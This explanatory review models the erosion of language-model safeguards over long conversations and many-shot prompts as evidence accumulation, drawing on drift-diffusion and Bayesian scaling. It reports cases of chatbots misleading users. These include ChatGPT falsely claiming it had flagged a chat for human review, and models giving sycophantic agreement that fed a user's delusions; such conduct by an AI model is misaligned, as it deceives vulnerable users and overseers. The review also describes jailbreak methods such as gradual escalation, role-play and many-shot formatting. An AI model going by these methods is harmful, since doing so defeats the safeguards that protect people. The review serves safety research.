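# Long Conversations as Evidence Accumulation Toward Unsafe Behavior in Language Models

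## How long conversations lead models to unsafe replies

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to decline requests for harmful help. This training works fairly well when a harmful question is asked outright in the first message, but less well when the same question comes after dozens of messages or at the end of a very long prompt. A model that refused early in a conversation sometimes complies later, although the model itself has not changed. One possible explanation, drawn from the psychology of decision making, is that each message acts as evidence, and the model complies once the accumulated evidence passes some level.

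### What a model carries from one message to the next

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, a program picks one, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. In a chat, the text so far includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), every user message, and every reply the model has already produced. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same throughout the conversation.

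The text of a conversation is normally the model's only memory of it. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, relied on this when they pasted a researcher's conversation with GPT-5.0 Instant into five other models. Each model continued as if the earlier replies were its own, because it receives a pasted history in the same form as a real one. The context window limits how much text fits. The original ChatGPT had room for 4,096 tokens, about 3,000 words, and soon lost the start of a conversation, while some current models take more than a million tokens. Some products save notes from one chat for use in the next, but the model receives those notes as text too.

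Length matters because models adapt to the text in their context window. After ten examples of a pattern, a model tends to produce an eleventh, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. It makes chatbots useful, but enough text that favors one behavior can also override behavior learned in training.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and judges

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request it judges harmful. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it to refuse by reinforcing replies that decline. Salmani and Lewis (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* that most of this training uses short, single-prompt examples with feedback on isolated replies. A turn is one user message and the reply that follows it, so a refusal at turn thirty depends on the model generalizing from what it learned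 at turn one. Models can also respond without fully refusing or complying. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes "safe completions", a training method that steers GPT-5 toward a partial or high-level answer where full detail could be unsafe.

A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to do what its safety training was meant to prevent. Researchers compare jailbreaks by their attack success rate, the share of attempts that end in an unsafe reply. When there are thousands of replies, researchers usually use another program, called the judge, to label the unsafe ones.

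A jailbreak's measured success rate can depend mostly on the choice of judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight kinds of jailbreak against three small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. One jailbreak, which translates the request into a language that is rare in training data, succeeded in 96.0% of cases under a judge that only looks for stock refusal phrases, but in 2.7% under a judge that also rates how specific and convincing the reply is. Part of the gap comes from replies that only translate the request back into English, which contain neither a refusal phrase nor any help. One model did this in 31 of 50 final replies.

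The choice of judge can even reverse which model appears more vulnerable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak that a rule-based judge scored at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge scored it at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that judges define success differently, so percentages from different papers are rarely comparable. Comparing turns within one study is more reliable, provided the judge errs about as often on late replies as on early ones.

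The number of attempts also matters, because a common version of the rate counts a request as broken if any attempt succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 90 independent attempts will succeed about 60% of the time. A long conversation also contains many attempts, so failures would rise somewhat with length even without any accumulation of evidence.

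### Three things that "long" can mean

A many-shot prompt is a single long prompt containing dozens or hundreds of examples of the unwanted behavior, with the real request at the end. The model replies once, so there is no conversation in the ordinary sense. Unsafe replies become more likely as the number of examples grows, and the increase follows a fairly predictable curve.

In a multi-turn attack, a person or program spreads the jailbreak over several messages. The attack typically opens with something harmless and moves toward the target in small steps, building each request on the model's earlier replies. The model's own text is therefore part of what pushes it toward an unsafe reply.

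Long conversations can also lead to unsafe replies when the user is not trying to defeat a safeguard and only wants company, advice or help with an idea.

### Deliberate escalation

Salmani and Lewis followed persistent attacks much further than most studies do. They had one copy of a model play a user with a fixed harmful aim, and a second copy of the same model answer. Each conversation ran to the 51st reply (depth 101, counting messages from both sides). They tested three open-weight models on two harmful requests, with 2,500 conversations for each combination. Across the six combinations, 85–100% of first replies were safe, compared with 15–44% of last replies. In a shorter experiment, which explored every branch of a tree with two possible messages at each step, 38–61% of sixth replies were safe. Most of the decline came early. Averaged over the six combinations, the share of safe replies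 fell from 96% at the first reply to 49% by the sixth and 31% by the 51st.

As the conversations went on, the judge rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe, while the model's replies kept getting worse. This is the paper's most useful observation for an accumulation account, because replies that depended only on the latest message should have improved. Something earlier in the conversation seems to keep affecting the model's replies. The evidence is only suggestive, since a mildly worded follow-up can still pursue the original aim, and a single automated judge, Llama Guard, scored both sides of the conversation.

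For commercial models there are figures from Cisco, the networking company. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a report dated May 2026, tested 15 models from five developers with 30,090 single-turn prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. Attack success rates ran from 2.19% to 64.91% on single turns and from 7.89% to 88.30% over multiple turns. Some of the models moved a long way between the two tests:

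| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

All three Amazon models failed less often in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test, so longer conversations do not always produce higher failure rates. But the two tests also use different kinds of attack. The single-turn prompts include disguises such as impersonation and paraphrase, while the multi-turn attacker adapts to each reply, so the gap between the columns does not measure the effect of adding turns to one fixed request. The multi-turn rate is also a share of attacks rather than conversations, and a conversation held about 4.8 attacks on average. Of the five attack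 strategies that Conley and Chang compared, gradual escalation had the lowest success rate, 20.04%, against 29.89% for role-play. This fits the accumulation idea somewhat poorly, because gradual escalation is the strategy that most resembles it.

The models were tested without the filters and system prompts of finished products, and the report used success labels from Cisco's existing data without rechecking them. In July 2026, The Next Web reported the same range in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. The headline mentions only bioweapons, but the 88% in Cisco's report covers all its categories of harm, from murder to the extraction of hidden prompts.

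### Ordinary long chats

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade." In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it may give an answer that goes against the safeguards. The statement carries weight because OpenAI can see how its product behaves at scale, but it included no numbers.

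*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes a case with a complete transcript. In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, began a conversation with ChatGPT that ran to more than a million words and 300 hours over about three weeks. He came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the world's technical infrastructure was in imminent danger. He is now suing OpenAI, according to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026).

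Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the transcript from Brooks and analyzed it in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025). ChatGPT kept misleading Brooks even after he had seen through the delusion. When he asked it to report itself, it replied that it had flagged the conversation for human review, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot do this.

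Adler also ran the transcript through classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, which OpenAI had developed in research with MIT and released publicly. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of the ChatGPT messages Adler scored showed "unwavering agreement" with the user, and more than 90% affirmed the user's uniqueness. These overall shares don't distinguish a model that agreed with everything from the first day from one that slid into agreement over three weeks. Although the Brooks transcript is strong evidence that a long conversation went badly wrong, it is only weak evidence that the length was the cause.

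*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with and flattering the user, appeared in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. Declarations of romantic interest and chatbot claims to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations. Safeguards may have weakened as conversations went on, or such messages may have kept people talking, and Moore and colleagues allow for both explanations. Chatbots can also start well and then fail in short conversations. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) draws on real ChatGPT conversations of two to five turns in which the first reply meets its requirements and a later one violates them. Because it selected conversations for that pattern, they don't show how often the pattern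 occurs.

Nicholls and colleagues provide better evidence of cause and effect, because they gave every model the same history. In that conversation, a researcher played a user who increasingly believed that reality is a simulation. The team sent each model the same 12 worrying messages with none of the history, with its first 50 turns, or with all 116, and human raters scored the replies. GPT-4o's average risk score, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with 50 turns and 2.12 with all 116. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant challenged the delusion or pointed the user to help more often as they received more of the history. Nicholls and colleagues write that a model can treat earlier dialogue "as a worldview to inherit or as evidence to evaluate". The individual scores are rough because they rest on one reply per message, and the later history was more extreme as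 well as longer. Still, any theory of accumulation has to allow for the same history moving different models in opposite directions.

### The hypothesis, and two accumulators

The hypothesis is that each message acts as a piece of evidence about whether to comply. A plausible reason for asking, or a partial answer the model has already given, may push toward compliance, while an open statement of harmful intent pushes toward refusal. The evidence adds up from turn to turn, with some randomness, and the model complies once the total passes a certain level. Psychologists use a model of this form to describe quick choices between two options. They call it the diffusion model, and it is unrelated to the diffusion models that generate images. The level is called the bound, the average evidence added per turn is the drift, and the total before the conversation begins is the starting point.

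No published study appears to have fitted the diffusion model to jailbreak data, so its usefulness here is unproven. Even if long conversations are risky, the diffusion model applies only if earlier messages keep their effect and the outcome changes once their combined effect reaches a certain level. Language models also have no dedicated place to store a running total, so if one exists, the language model has to rebuild it from the text at every turn.

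Discussions of the subject often confuse two accumulators. The one in the hypothesis is inside the model, and the model complies when the total reaches the bound. The other is in a separate monitoring program, which adds up signs of danger in the conversation and raises an alarm when they pass a threshold. Salmani and Lewis, for instance, call for safeguards that "account for risk accumulating across turns", which could describe either one.

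Confusing the model's bound with the monitor's threshold matters in practice because raising the bound delays unsafe compliance, while raising the threshold delays the alarm. Engineers can set the threshold directly, but they can only infer the bound from the model's behavior and change it indirectly, such as through training. The model and the monitor can also fail separately. In the Brooks case, ChatGPT kept agreeing, and according to Adler, OpenAI had classifiers that could detect this, but their signal was disconnected from the rest of its safety system.

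The two accumulators can also feed each other. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs. A separate model writes the notes, which can then become part of the text ChatGPT uses to produce replies in later chats. OpenAI reports that these summaries, together with new training, improved safe responses in long test conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, but it does not give the underlying rates.

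## The diffusion model written for a conversation

The diffusion model grew out of the practical statistical problem of when to stop collecting data and choose between two hypotheses. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a solution in 1943 and published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). After each observation, the tester calculates its probability under each hypothesis, takes the logarithm of the ratio, and adds the result to a running total. Testing stops when the total reaches an upper limit, which favors one hypothesis, or a lower limit, which favors the other. The test therefore tends to end sooner when the data clearly favor one hypothesis. A program that monitors conversations can use the same rule.

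### From a counter to a diffusion

Psychologists later applied the idea to people. Ratcliff (1978), in *A Theory of Memory Retrieval*, used it to explain recognition tests, in which a person studies a list of words and then decides whether a test word was on it. Ratcliff pictured the comparison of the test word with a word in memory as a counter that goes up by one for each feature that matches and down by one for each feature that doesn't. The two words count as a match if the counter reaches some number A, and as a mismatch if it falls to zero. Probability theorists know this as the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler wins or loses a dollar at a time until one side has all the money.

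If the steps become very small and very frequent, the counter turns into a diffusion, a continuous path with a random wobble. Ratcliff preferred this version partly because its average speed and its randomness are separate quantities, whereas in the counter a single probability fixes both. The equation for the path is short:

dX = v dt + s dW

X is the accumulated evidence, v is the drift, dt is a brief time, and s dW is random noise of size s that averages to zero. The path begins at a starting point z, between a lower bound at 0 and an upper bound at a, and the person responds when it reaches either bound. The last parameter, the non-decision time, covers everything else, such as reading the word and pressing the key.

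The unit of evidence is arbitrary. Doubling v, s, z and a together doesn't change the predictions, so researchers usually fix one of them. The examples below all use s = 1.

### What it explains in people

The chance that the path reaches the upper bound first is:

P(upper) = (1 − exp(−2vz/s²)) / (1 − exp(−2va/s²))

With no drift this becomes z/a, so a path that starts midway has an even chance of ending at either bound. Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, also give formulas for how long the decision takes. For a path that starts midway, with each bound 2 units away, the two sets of formulas give these values:

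| Drift v | Chance of reaching the upper bound | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 3.0 |
| 1 | 98% | 1.9 |

The model's choices are slowest when their probabilities are closest to 50%, as people's choices tend to be. The formulas also reproduce the speed-accuracy tradeoff. If the bounds move in from 2 units to 1 while the drift stays at 0.5, the mean time falls from 3.0 to 0.9, but the chance of reaching the correct bound falls from 88% to 73%. People in a hurry similarly decide on less evidence, so their answers are more affected by noise.

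The diffusion model also accounts for why most responses come fairly quickly and a few take very long. *The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) explains this geometrically. Making a path slightly less steep barely delays its arrival at the bound if the path is steep, but delays it much more if the path is shallow. Lowering the drift therefore delays slow responses more than fast ones, typically about four times as much. Moving the bounds apart delays slow responses only about twice as much as fast ones.

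This difference lets researchers infer causes from response times. Ratcliff and McKoon had people judge which way a field of dots was moving. Changing only the drift could account for the effect of harder displays, and changing only the bounds could account for the effect of instructions to hurry. When one answer was correct more often than the other, people developed a bias that appeared in both the starting point and the drift. These results are the main reason to hope that different defenses against jailbreaks might also change different parameters.

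### The terms in a conversation

Each term has a fairly natural counterpart in a chat, except the lower bound.

| Term | In a laboratory decision | In a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Milliseconds | Turns, or examples in a many-shot prompt |
| Drift | Average evidence from the display | Average push toward an unsafe reply per turn or example |
| Noise | Variation from moment to moment | Variation in the wording of messages and in the sampling of replies |
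| Starting point | Leaning before the display appears | Leaning before the first user message |
| Upper bound | One answer | An unsafe reply |
| Lower bound | The other answer | Usually none |
| Non-decision time | Seeing the display and pressing the key | Opening turns that contain nothing harmful to comply with |

In the laboratory, both bounds are absorbing, meaning the process stops when it reaches either one. A refusal rarely stops a conversation, because the user can rephrase the request or ask for something smaller. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on nine language models, each of which refused a large request and then received a smaller version of it. All nine complied with the smaller request more often than they did after refusing an unrelated request. A refusal is therefore an event along the path that can affect what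 comes later.

That leaves one absorbing bound, at the unsafe reply. This bound is partly the researcher's choice, since the conversation could continue after the first unsafe reply but the researcher may stop counting there. If a product closes the chat after a refusal, the lower bound returns and the two-bound formula applies again.

Models with one bound have a long history outside psychology. Lee and Whitmore (2006), in *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis*, review their use in modeling machine failure, patient survival and the length of strikes. In the strike model, which dates from 1972, the moving quantity is the distance between the positions of management and labor, and the strike ends when that distance reaches zero. A persistent user and a reluctant chatbot resemble the two sides of a strike more than they resemble a person judging dots.

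### How many turns until failure

Let b be the distance from the starting point to the bound. If the drift is positive, the turns to failure follow what statisticians call the inverse Gaussian or Wald distribution:

f(t) = b / √(2πs²t³) × exp(−(b − vt)² / (2s²t))

Its mean is b/v and its variance is bs²/v³. Like the response times of people, it has a long tail to the right.

Suppose that a conversation starts 6 units below the bound and each turn adds 0.5 on average. The mean is then 12 turns and the standard deviation is 6.9. Now compare two defenses, one that increases the distance to 9 and another that leaves the distance alone but cuts the drift to 1/3:

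| Distance b | Drift v | Mean turns to failure | Standard deviation | Failed by turn 6 | Failed by turn 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/2 | 12 | 6.9 | 16% | 88% |
| 9 | 1/2 | 18 | 8.5 | 1% | 68% |
| 6 | 1/3 | 18 | 12.7 | 8% | 69% |

Both defenses raise the mean to 18 turns, but in six-turn conversations the lower drift allows about seven times as many failures as the greater distance. A test that stopped at turn 20 and reported only the attack success rate would show almost no difference between the two defenses.

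The two cases differ in the spread of their failure times. With s = 1, the drift is the square root of the ratio of the mean to the variance, and the distance is the mean times the drift. For the second row, the drift is √(18/72) = 0.5 and the distance is 18 × 0.5 = 9. Estimation is harder in practice because many test conversations stop before they fail. Lee and Whitmore warn that such unfinished cases, or a small sample, can hide the details of the spread and make drift and distance hard to estimate separately. They cannot be estimated separately from a study that reports only averages.

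Everything changes when the drift is negative, so that the average turn pushes the language model back toward refusal. An unlucky run of noise can still carry the total to the bound, but most conversations never get there. Moving the lower bound infinitely far away in the two-bound formula gives the chance of ever failing:

P(ever fails) = exp(−2|v|b/s²)

With v = −0.25 and b = 6, this probability is exp(−3), or about 5 percent. Medical statisticians call the remaining share the cure rate. *Joint Modeling of Multiple Longitudinal Biomarkers and Survival Outcomes via Threshold Regression* (2025) uses the term for the share of patients who never reach the harmful event.

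The sign of the drift therefore matters more than its exact size. If the drift is positive, every conversation eventually fails, and moving the bound farther away only delays failure in proportion to the distance. If the drift is negative, extra distance helps much more. Increasing it from 6 to 9 in the last example cuts the chance of ever failing from about 5% to about 1%. At exactly zero drift, failure is certain if the conversation goes on forever, but the mean number of turns before it is infinite. Real conversations end, so a small positive drift can be harmless over ten turns and serious over a thousand.

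### What failure times cannot separate

The formulas for one bound depend on the distance b from the starting point to the bound, but not on either position separately. A conversation that starts at 0 with the bound at 9 has the same distribution of failure times as one that starts at −3 with the bound at 6, so failure times cannot be used to distinguish them. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, a review of 28 publications that use accumulation models for behavior in traffic, state the same limit for drivers and pedestrians. Steingroever, Wabersich and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Modeling across-trial variability in the Wald drift rate parameter*, set the starting point to zero and define the threshold as the distance from it, which avoids the problem by not separating the two.

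For jailbreaks, failure times cannot show whether a system prompt made the language model more cautious from the outset or made it require more evidence before complying. More conversations of the same kind would not help. Separating the two explanations requires another measurement, such as a signal inside the language model that directly tracks the total evidence accumulated.

A steadily falling bound is just as hard to distinguish from a faster drift. Some psychologists use bounds that fall over time, and *CogFormer* (Huang, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) lists the choice between fixed and falling bounds among the usual variants of the diffusion model. If the bound falls by c units every turn, the gap between the total and the bound closes at an average rate of v + c. Failure depends only on that gap, so the failure times are the same as with a fixed bound and a drift of v + c. OpenAI's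 statement that safety training may degrade in long exchanges sounds like a falling bound, whereas the accumulation hypothesis puts the change in the total. If the bound falls steadily, both explanations fit the failure times equally well.

*Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model* (Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues, 2019) proves that, with two absorbing bounds, choices and decision times together determine both the drift and the bounds, even when the bounds move over time. The proof assumes that the path starts midway between the bounds and has nonzero drift. The proof works because some decisions end at each bound at every moment, and the log-odds of the choice (the logarithm of the ratio of the two choices' probabilities) show how high the bounds are at that moment. A conversation that can only fail or continue has just one bound, so it provides no such comparison.

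### A bound or a graded readout

A model of accumulating evidence does not need a bound. Under a graded readout, the language model complies at each turn with a probability that depends on its current log-odds. This probability is 1% at log-odds of −4.6, 50% at zero, and 99% at +4.6. The log-odds can rise from turn to turn just as they do with a bound, but no particular level triggers the unsafe reply, and a language model that complied at turn eight may refuse at turn nine.

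Ratcliff's theory already contained a similar idea. In some memory experiments, people must answer at a signal, whether or not they are ready. Ratcliff modeled these experiments without bounds, so the person answers yes if the total is above its starting value at the signal and no if it is below. A chatbot similarly has to reply whenever the user sends a message. But Ratcliff's rule gives a definite answer for a given total, while a graded readout gives a probability.

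The two accounts can produce similar failure times. If the log-odds of an unsafe reply start at −6 and rise by 0.5 every turn, about 11% of conversations have contained an unsafe reply by turn 6 and 87% by turn 12. The diffusion model with b = 6 and v = 0.5 gives 16% and 61%. Modest changes to the parameters would shrink these differences, so a rough fit to either curve is weak evidence for that account over the other.

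A smooth, S-shaped rise in compliance is also consistent with both a graded readout and a two-bound diffusion. A graded readout produces the curve by converting log-odds into probability. In a diffusion that starts midway between its two bounds, the log-odds of ending at the upper bound are va/s², so the same curve appears as the drift v increases.

The accounts differ more clearly in what happens after the first failure. In the graded example, the language model complies only half the time at turn 12, although 87% of conversations have already failed at least once. If the model always stayed unsafe after its first failure, the two percentages would be equal. In Salmani and Lewis's experiment, 31% of the 51st replies were safe. For the same reason, this equals the share of conversations that stayed safe throughout only if no model returned to safe replies after an unsafe one.

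The accounts also differ when the conversation up to a given turn is fixed, so that sampling the next reply is the only source of randomness. Under a strict bound at the level of turns, nearly all repeated samples should comply or nearly all should refuse, whereas a graded readout allows any mixture.

Some evidence supports mixtures. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) studied a reasoning model that was smaller than DeepSeek-R1 and trained on its output. Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer. For a prompt about identity theft, one opening sentence in the reasoning led to compliance in all 15 continuations, while another with nearly the same meaning consistently led to refusal. The same prompt could therefore lead to either outcome, which favors a graded readout at the level of the turn. Within the reply, however, one sentence largely settled the outcome, which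 looks more like crossing a bound. The language model may have a graded readout between turns and something closer to a commitment inside each reply.

### Where the translation strains

Ratcliff and McKoon advise using the diffusion model only for decisions that take less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds on average and have a single stage, which excludes reasoning tasks, for example. A conversation of thirty turns meets neither condition, because it can last for hours and the language model makes a new decision in every reply. The diffusion model's success with quick human choices therefore lends little support to its use here. The mathematics of reaching a bound has better support, since engineers and medical statisticians have long applied it to processes that take years.

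Turns also come in whole numbers, so a total that changes once per turn usually lands somewhat beyond the bound, whereas the continuous path touches it exactly. If each turn adds a single normally distributed step, the mean in the first example rises from 12 turns to a little over 13. This error is small when a conversation takes many turns to fail and large when two or three are enough.

Turns may not be the right measure of time, because one message can contain a single sentence and the next several pages. Lee and Whitmore describe the same issue for cars, which age with both the calendar and the mileage, and suggest a weighted sum of the two. The equivalent for a chat might combine turns and tokens, with a weight that would also have to be estimated from the data.

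Conversations also differ from one another. A request for insults and a request for malware are unlikely to have the same drift, and pooling them can make failures look more spread out than they are for either. Ratcliff let the drift vary from trial to trial for a similar reason, but it is difficult to measure how much it varies. Steingroever and colleagues simulated 30 participants with 120 trials each and tried to recover the parameters they had put in. They recovered the average drift and the threshold well, but not the variation in drift. Including that variation in the fit still helped them estimate the other parameters.

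The evidence may also leak, meaning that its effect fades over the conversation. If a fixed fraction of the total disappears every turn, the total stops growing once the loss equals the gain. With a drift of 0.5 and a leak of 10% per turn, it levels off near 5, just below a bound of 6. Failures would then depend on noise, and more turns of the same kind would raise the risk much less than the basic formulas predict. At least seven of the traffic models that Bontje and colleagues reviewed include a leak.

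Traffic is a useful comparison because the evidence changes while a person is deciding, and other people react. In nearly all the reviewed publications, the drift varies as the situation unfolds. According to Bontje and colleagues, several comparisons suggest that accumulated evidence predicts the timing of responses better than a threshold on the evidence at a given moment. However, accumulation models did not consistently beat other kinds of models, and most of the publications report no tests on new data. The traffic research shows that the approach can work outside the laboratory, though with more parameters and weaker tests.

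The attacker's behavior is the most serious problem for the basic diffusion model, which assumes that each step is independent of the steps before it. An attacker who meets a refusal may soften the next message, and one who gets a partial answer may build on it, so the next step depends on the path so far. The language model's own replies have a similar effect. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* tested nine models and found that making a larger request first raised compliance above the level of a direct request in some model families and lowered it in others. A harmless opening question that the language model answered lowered compliance in all nine, so even the direction of a step can be hard to guess from the message alone. An estimate of drift therefore describes the attacker and the language model together, and a more skillful attacker could raise it without any change in the language model.

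## How much each example adds: many-shot prompts and drift

Drift is simplest to study in many-shot prompts. The attacker writes the whole prompt in advance, so nobody adjusts it in response to a refusal, and the researcher can set the exact number of examples. If examples act as evidence, the change in the probability of an unsafe reply with more examples should show how much each one adds.

### Examples as evidence

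One explanation of in-context learning treats the language model as if it were weighing hypotheses about the text in its context window. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, that the assistant in the dialogue declines harmful requests or that it answers everything. Suppose also that the second has a starting probability of 1 in 1,000, and that an example of the assistant complying with a harmful request is three times as probable under it as under the first. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, each such example triples the odds that the assistant answers everything. Those odds start at 1 to 999, reach 729 to 999 after six examples, and exceed 1 to 1 after the seventh.

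Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds start at −6.9, and each example adds 1.1, the logarithm of three. This sum is the running total in Wald's test. The prior probability sets the starting point, and the drift is the average amount that an example adds.

If all the examples are equally informative, the total evidence grows in proportion to their number. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) confirms this for an ideal Bayesian predictor on an artificial task, using 2,000 random prompts at each of seven lengths from 1 to 64 examples. The total stayed at zero when the examples could not distinguish between the possible tasks. A real language model may use its examples less efficiently.

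### Many-shot jailbreaking

Context windows grew during 2023 to as many as ten million tokens, which made a new kind of attack possible. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used a model without safety training to write hundreds of exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. They shuffled these exchanges and formatted them as a dialogue to make each many-shot prompt.

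Most of their tests used Claude 2.0, a 2023 model from Anthropic. With eight examples or fewer, at most about 1% of its replies were harmful in any of four categories of request. With 205 examples, the share ranged from 39% for violent or hateful content to 73% for deception, and was still rising. Other behaviors needed fewer examples. Claude 2.0 insulted users in more than half of its replies after about eight examples. After about 128, it and four other models, including GPT-4, gave psychopathic answers to yes-or-no personality questions almost every time.

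Attack success rates say little while nearly all replies are still refusals, so Anil and colleagues also measured the probability that the model assigned to particular harmful replies. The average negative log-probability, which measures how surprising such a reply is to the model, follows a power law:

−E[log P] = Cn^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, C sets the height of the curve, α sets how fast it falls, and K is the level it approaches in very long prompts. If K is zero and α is 0.5, quadrupling the number of examples halves the surprise.

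Curves of the same shape appeared on six harmless benchmarks, including trivia and logic questions, so the attack probably relies on ordinary in-context learning. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had steeper curves, meaning they learned faster from the examples. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) also found the power law in Llama 3.1 8B. Their fine-tuning flattened its slope, which the fine-tuning by Anil and colleagues had not done.

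Changing the speaker labels moved the whole curve but hardly affected its slope. This resembles a change in starting point with no change in drift, but the match is loose because C multiplies the surprise, whereas a starting point adds to the log-odds.

The variety of the examples also matters. Examples of discrimination alone did not get Claude 2.0 to comply with requests for deception, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception itself. In most other categories, mismatched examples worked less well than matched ones, though adding more of them still helped. The Bayesian account can explain why variety matters, because a hundred examples on one topic could come from an assistant that fails to refuse only on that topic, while varied examples are better evidence of an assistant that answers everything.

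Converting the success rates into log-odds gives a rough estimate of drift. These are the figures for deception:

| Examples | Harmful replies | Log-odds | Added per example since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2% | −4.4 | |
| 16 | 5.9% | −2.8 | 0.21 |
| 32 | 18.4% | −1.5 | 0.08 |
| 64 | 36.7% | −0.5 | 0.03 |
| 128 | 51.2% | 0.0 | 0.01 |
| 205 | 72.7% | 1.0 | 0.01 |

An example added around the hundredth had about a twentieth of the effect of one added around the twelfth. Some of this decline may come from pooling different requests. If some requests succeed after ten examples and others need several hundred, the overall success rate rises quickly at first and slowly later, even if the drift for each request is constant.

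The power law could also arise without the language model adding anything up. Anil and colleagues describe a simplified model in which one attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier text, averages the examples. As the number of examples, n, grows, the average becomes steadier and the expected success rate approaches its limit with a gap proportional to 1/n, which is a power law. Unlike a sum, an average of weak examples doesn't keep growing as more are added, so the success rate on very long prompts could level off far below 100%. Anil and colleagues left it to later work to test whether real models use this mechanism.

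### A Bayesian curve with constant drift

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a curve directly from Bayes' rule and compared it with the power law. With two possible behaviors, the probability that the model assigns to another example of the same kind after n examples is:

p(n) = (P₁^(Kn+1) ρ₁ + P₂^(Kn+1) ρ₂) / (P₁^(Kn) ρ₁ + P₂^(Kn) ρ₂)

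The two values of ρ are the prior probabilities of the behaviors. P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of such an example under each behavior. K measures efficiency, the number of full Bayesian updates one example is worth, and is unrelated to the K in the power law.

The odds between the behaviors are the ratio of the two terms in the denominator, so the log-odds are:

ln(ρ₁/ρ₂) + Kn ln(P₁/P₂)

This is linear in n, so the drift is constant at K ln(P₁/P₂) per example. In the earlier illustration, with a prior of 1 in 1,000 and a ratio of three, the odds become even between the sixth and seventh examples at full efficiency, and after about 63 examples at an efficiency of 0.1.

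Arora and colleagues first tested the curve on small models they trained on artificial data. Efficiency tended to rise with example length, as it should if longer examples carry more information. When they fitted several curves to the first 5% of the data and predicted the rest, the Bayesian curve had the lowest error.

Arora and colleagues then tested seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The average error, relative to the mean probability, was 16.3% for the Bayesian curve, 16.8% for the power law and 16.0% for a logistic curve. Most differences between the curves were not statistically significant. They conclude that the behavior of real models is compatible with Bayesian learning, but that they have not proved the models learn this way.

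A curve with constant drift described these models about as well as curves without that restriction, so a good fit to a learning curve's shape is weak evidence about whether later examples add less than earlier ones.

### The belief dynamics model

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, built diminishing returns into the formula. They also included steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to change its behavior. Their model is:

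log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The log-odds are for the unwanted behavior. N is the number of examples, b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering, and γ is the strength of the evidence. The parameter α lies between 0 and 1, and higher values make returns diminish faster. The steering strength is m, and the parameter a converts it into log-odds. Steering shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains, so it acts like a change in the prior.

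The term N^(1−α) takes two steps to derive. In the experiments, every example matches the unwanted behavior and contradicts the alternative, so an ideal Bayesian learner would gain the same evidence from each one, and the total would be proportional to N. But measured predictions improve as a power law, which suggests that the nth example contributes only about A/n^α, where A is a constant. Adding up these contributions from 1 to N gives approximately:

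A/(1−α) × N^(1−α)

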